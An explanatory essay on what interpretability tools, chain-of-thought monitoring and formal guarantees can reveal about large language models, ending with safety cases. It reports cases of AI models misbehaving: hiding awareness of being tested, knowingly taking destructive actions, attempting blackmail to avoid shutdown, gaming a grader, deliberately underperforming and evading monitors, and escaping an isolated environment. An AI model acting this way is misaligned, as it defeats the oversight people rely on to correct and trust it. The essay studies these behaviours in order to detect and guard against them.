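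In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director considers it very likely that everything a network does has a good explanation, but he puts the chance that finding one is not much harder than training the network below 50%. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes ARC's researchers obsolete.

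## What can be read and what can be guaranteed in today's large language models

The transformers in those experiments picked the largest of four numbers or had random weights. A *large language model* is a much bigger transformer, with billions of parameters. It learns to predict the next token of text and then receives further training as an assistant. Nobody can fully reverse-engineer such a model or run a verifier on it. Developers rely on partial readings of the network and on guarantees about limited properties of the system around it, such as the format of an answer.

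### Model internals in system cards

Developers describe their tests of a new model in a *system card*. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses interpretability partly to check whether its other tests can be trusted. Its *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards. The card includes its analyses of the model's internals under "Reliability of this alignment assessment". *Alignment* is how well a model's behavior matches what people intend. The analyses take up about four of the card's more than 200 pages.

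A model may behave well only because it recognises that it is being tested. In its June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model recognised tests at significant rates and didn't always say so. Anthropic also reported that the model sometimes took destructive actions to serve a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicated it was aware of breaking the rules at the time.

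"Aware" here probably means that certain patterns of activity were present. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of Anthropic's methods for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, describes a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a layer's activity into many simpler patterns. Labels for these patterns include "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". Each label is an interpretation, so it needs a further test, such as suppressing the pattern and watching what the model does.

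Anthropic suppressed the patterns in Claude Opus 4.6 for recognising a test. The model then cooperated modestly more with misuse, while most other results hardly changed, according to a passage Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic gives two possible reasons. The model may behave worse when it thinks a situation is real, or checking whether it is being tested may be part of how it spots misuse, in which case the suppression removed a useful skill. Mowshowitz says it shouldn't be very difficult to find out which is right.

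### Reading words before the model writes them

The most detailed work on this in 2026 is *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Gurnee and colleagues. Their *Jacobian lens* turns the activity in a middle layer into a ranked list of words that the model is disposed to say, now or later. They used it mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

At each token, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers, *h*, which every layer updates. The lens estimates how a small change in *h* would affect the final layer. These effects are gradients, and they differ between contexts, so the researchers average them over 1,000 prompts to get a table *J* for each layer. Apart from a rescaling step,

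word scores = *U* · *J* · *h*

where *U* is the table that the model itself uses to turn its final list into scores for words. For example, suppose that raising one number in *h* by 1 raises the score for "spider" by 4 in half of all contexts and by 0 in the others. The lens uses the average, 2. If the number is currently 3, it adds 6 to the score for "spider" in every context.

The lens is therefore a linear approximation of all the later layers, much like the witnesses for the toxicity predictor. But nobody trained the language model to stay close to the lens, and the lens uses a single table per layer for every prompt. A reading can be wrong for a particular prompt, so Gurnee and colleagues tested the readings by changing them.

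Researchers prompted a model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the model's activity and left the rest of the activity unchanged. If the "spider" and "ant" directions are perpendicular, an activity with 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant" becomes one with 1 unit of "spider" and 5 of "ant". After the swap, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

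Across 50 such questions, the exchange produced the intended new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. To check whether the "ant" direction contained some of the answer "6", the researchers also exchanged the answers directly. That worked only in later layers, which suggests the model used the animal to compute the number.

In another test, the researchers located each unspoken concept without the lens and split its representation in two. The part that the lens can express held only about 10–15% of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28% of trials, and in 6% once they stopped it from influencing the lens part. This is strong evidence that the lens finds something the model uses, and much stronger evidence than a plausible-looking list of words.

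### What the lens misses

The same paper shows that a model can use information without the lens revealing it. In one experiment, the model continued a passage whose lines all broke at about the same width. It broke its own lines at about that width too, so it must have tracked their length, but the lens showed no numbers. When the researchers asked the model for the length of a line, numbers appeared in the lens, and changing them changed the answer.

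In a Spanish passage, replacing "Spanish" with "French" made the model name Victor Hugo as an author in the passage's language, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the lens covers deliberate reasoning and reporting much better than routine processing. They warn that, with enough training, harmful behaviour could become routine and the lens could miss it.

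The lens has other limitations. It can show only concepts that correspond to a single token, so "prompt injection" (instructions hidden in material the model processes) appears as two separate words. It doesn't show how concepts relate, so "user", "deceive" and "model" could mean that the user is deceiving the model or that the model is deceiving the user. Readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise, and the researchers can't make sense of some readings from later layers.

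The lens still revealed things that would matter to a safety reviewer. In a staged scenario, Sonnet 4.5 read emails revealing that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. Before the model wrote anything, the lens showed "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional". The model didn't attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs. When the researchers removed the directions for "fake", "fictional" and similar words, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. It still didn't attempt blackmail in most runs, so recognising the test was only part of the reason for its good behaviour.

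The researchers also examined two models that had learned undesirable behavior in earlier experiments. One aimed for high scores from the software that graded it in training, and hid this from users. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in the lens even on unrelated questions such as 17 times 23, and never appeared in a comparison model. This is encouraging, but the researchers already knew which words to look for. An auditor facing an unfamiliar model would have to pick out the revealing words from long lists of ordinary ones.

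### Written reasoning as evidence

Many language models write intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Anyone can read these steps without special tools, and developers use software to search them for signs of misconduct. The steps are part of the computation, because the model uses its earlier text as input when it generates the rest. But the text may omit things that influenced the answer, just as the word "spider" didn't appear in the model's replies.

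OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, its most capable widely released model, reports that evidence from the chain of thought has become weaker. Compared with GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra has more control over what its chain of thought contains and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes got past the monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign of reasoning hidden inside innocent-looking text. It recommends developing audits that go beyond the chain of thought.

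Most of these results come from tests in which people instructed the model to hide, so they show that it can hide more than that it tends to. The overview states that Astra respects security boundaries better than Sol and that it received about half as many flags for serious misconduct in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. But if the flags depend partly on the chain of thought, a less revealing one would lower the count. Suppose, with invented figures, that Sol misbehaves 100 times and the monitor catches 90, while Astra misbehaves 90 times and the monitor catches 45. Astra would then receive half as many flags despite misbehaving only a tenth less often.

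A 2025 paper co-written by OpenAI researchers called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile", as Gizmodo noted. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was unusually good at controlling its written reasoning, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Changes in architecture could make the problem worse. According to Fortune (2026), Astra uses a *looped transformer*, which can pass its activations through the same layers repeatedly. Several safety experts feared that other companies would extend the technique until models reasoned without readable steps.

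### Four guarantees that are available

Some guarantees do exist for models of this size. They cover much narrower properties than "the model is safe".

| Guarantee | Property | Inputs covered | Largest model reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical bound | A failure is rarer than a stated rate, with stated confidence | Inputs drawn as in the test | Any that people can run, including GPT-6 Astra |
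| Text certificate | A filter still catches a harmful request | The request plus a limited number of added tokens | Llama 2, used as the filter |
| Enforced format | The finished output follows a grammar | All prompts | Commercial models such as GPT-4o |
| Proof about a program | The program meets its specification | All inputs that the specification allows | Commercial models of 2025, as authors of the program |

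A **statistical bound** requires only a count of failures. If a model fails with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives an upper limit on *p* of about 3/*n*. For the blackmail scenario, no attempts in 180 runs puts the average rate below about 1.7%, with 95% confidence.

That bound is correct for those six prompts and that model. But when the model's recognition of the test was suppressed, it attempted blackmail in 7% of runs. If a real situation has a similar effect, the bound is no use for predicting the model's behaviour there. More trials would only make the estimate of its behaviour under test conditions more precise.

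**Text certificates** cover small changes to a prompt. In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023), Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues protect a safety filter against attackers who append tokens to a harmful request. Their method runs the filter on the whole prompt, then without the last token, without the last two, and so on up to 20. If the attacker added at most 20 tokens, one of these 21 versions is the original request, so the method flags the altered prompt whenever the filter catches the original. With Llama 2 as the filter, this guarantee held for 92% of harmful prompts.

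The method needs much more computation if the attacker can insert tokens anywhere. For a 50-token prompt with up to three insertions, the program has to check 20,876 versions. More checks also produce more false alarms. If the filter wrongly flags 0.3% of harmless texts and its errors are independent, 21 checks flag about 6% of them. Randomized smoothing can also certify text classifiers, by changing words at random instead of adding noise. None of these certificates covers a paraphrase that changes every word.

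To enforce a format, software removes any next token that would break it and lets the model choose among the rest. When OpenAI introduced this for GPT-4o in 2024, outputs matched the required format in 100% of its test cases, while those of an older model without enforcement did so in under 40%. The guarantee can fail if the output gets cut off, and it doesn't cover the content. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 20%, "no" 10% and "it depends" 70%, but the format allows only "yes" or "no", it will answer "yes" two times out of three.

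Finally, a language model can write a **program with a proof** that it meets a formal specification. A small, trusted checker verifies the proof, so nobody has to trust the model. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (2025), Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues gave commercial models thousands of formal specifications. The models produced verified programs for 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language designed for such proofs, and 27% in Lean, a proof assistant that mathematicians also use. The specification can still be wrong. For example, if it requires only that a sorting program's output be in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input.

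The format rules and program proofs don't depend on the model's weights, so they don't get harder to apply as the model grows, but we also learn little about the model from them.

### Why "harmless" is hard to specify

To prove that a model never gives a harmful answer, someone would have to define harm in terms of the model's inputs and outputs, but whether an answer is harmful often depends on facts outside the conversation. For example, instructions for finding a security flaw can help an engineer protect a system or an attacker break into it, and both may type the same request.

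Anthropic offers its latest model in two versions with identical weights but different safeguards. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and goes to vetted users. Fable 5.1 lets everyone look for vulnerabilities in source code, but its filters still block some harmless requests as a precaution. These access policies are reasonable, and no property of a single answer could replace them.

Distance between texts is also a poor measure of how much their meanings differ. Changing "5 mg" to "50 mg" adds one character and may turn a safe dose into a fatal one. Developers could define harm as whatever a trained classifier flags, but a proof that a model's outputs are harmless would then be only as reliable as the classifier. The proof also would not cover someone who splits a dangerous project into questions that are each harmless on their own.

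### The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues proposed a more ambitious route in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). A system would need three parts: a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the world; a safety specification, which states the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee could limit the probability of harm rather than rule it out.

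Suppose, for example, that in an insulin controller's world model each unit lowers blood sugar by 20 points and everything else shifts it by at most 10. The specification requires a level of at least 70. For a patient at 120, two units could at worst lower the level to 120 − 40 − 10 = 70, so the verifier approves the dose. Three units could lower it to 50, so the verifier rejects that dose. The verifier can check each dose without examining the network that proposed it.

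If the patient has just exercised and each unit lowers the level by 30, the approved dose could also bring it to 50. The proof would still be valid, but its world model would be wrong. Andrew Dickson made this objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), arguing that nobody can model biology or society precisely enough, or measure their current state well enough, to give strong guarantees about the threats people fear most. There is also still no definition of harm.

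The proposal's supporters can reply that a world model may be cautious instead of exact. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues developed this idea in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024). Their method uses several theories of the world and bases its limit on the plausible ones that predict harm. In the insulin example, it might refuse a dose of two units as long as an effect of 30 points per unit was plausible. They tested it only on a toy problem. The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set aside £59 million for Safeguarded AI, a programme that Dalrymple designed along similar lines.

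This approach seems promising for machines with a limited job and well-understood physics, like the aircraft networks. A general assistant can affect the world through anything a person does after reading its answer, and nobody has a usable world model that covers those effects.

### How much interpretability can promise

Some interpretability researchers have lowered their expectations. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than much simpler linear classifiers at detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts, and the team reduced its work on the autoencoders. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, argued that year in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* that interpretability tools should be one imperfect layer of protection among several. A researcher who finds no sign of deception in a model can't be sure that the model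 isn't deceptive.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was more hopeful in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He compared the goal to a brain scan that could reveal a model's tendencies to lie or seek power, and he wanted tools by 2027 that could reliably detect most problems. He cited an exercise in which one team planted a fault in a model and several other teams looked for it, some of which used interpretability successfully in the search.

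The Jacobian lens supports part of Amodei's case, since it found planted faults with little effort, but it doesn't answer Nanda's objection. Gurnee and colleagues decline to claim that monitoring with the lens is sufficient, or that every sophisticated plan must appear in it. Like a counterexample from a verifier, a suspicious reading can be valuable even if the search was incomplete, but a clean reading doesn't prove that the model has no faults.

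### Combining the evidence in a safety case

A *safety case* can use evidence of such different strengths. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define it in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have used such arguments for decades.

Suppose a company wants to show that a coding agent won't leak customers' card numbers. The agent can communicate with the outside only through a small gateway program, which passes 1,000 approved messages such as "test 14 failed".

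| Step in the argument | Evidence | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The gateway is the only way out | Security tests | An overlooked route |
| The gateway passes only approved messages | Proof about the program | A mistake in the specification |
| The agent rarely tries to send card numbers in code | No attempts in 3,000 trials | Different behaviour outside trials |
| The agent doesn't treat the trials as fake | Readings of its internals and written reasoning | Recognition that the tools miss |

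The proof limits the damage but doesn't rule it out. A choice among 1,000 messages can carry about 10 bits, and a 16-digit number contains about 53, so an agent would need at least six messages to leak one. The trials put an upper limit of about 0.1% on how often the agent attempts a leak. Interpretability helps reviewers decide whether that limit applies outside the trials. If the lens showed "fake" throughout, they should give the 0.1% much less weight. If it didn't, they would have some reason for confidence, but not a new guarantee.

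The first step is a real concern, since Anthropic reports that an outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its isolated environment to read files outside it, though the company rates the incident as low severity. Reviewers also can't assume that the protections fail independently. A monitor that catches 90% of ordinary errors may catch far fewer deliberate leaks, because a model that can plan a leak may also be able to keep the plan out of its written reasoning. OpenAI lists several suitable protections for Astra, including stricter isolation, monitoring of complete runs and an alignment test that can block internal use. A safety case would also need an argument that these protections are enough together.

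A safety case can become a formality. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and that the people preparing it had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. Companies assessing their own models are similarly tempted to assume the models are safe, so outsiders need to be able to challenge each step, and new evidence has to be able to change the conclusion. In 2026, for example, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" after incidents during its cybersecurity tests.
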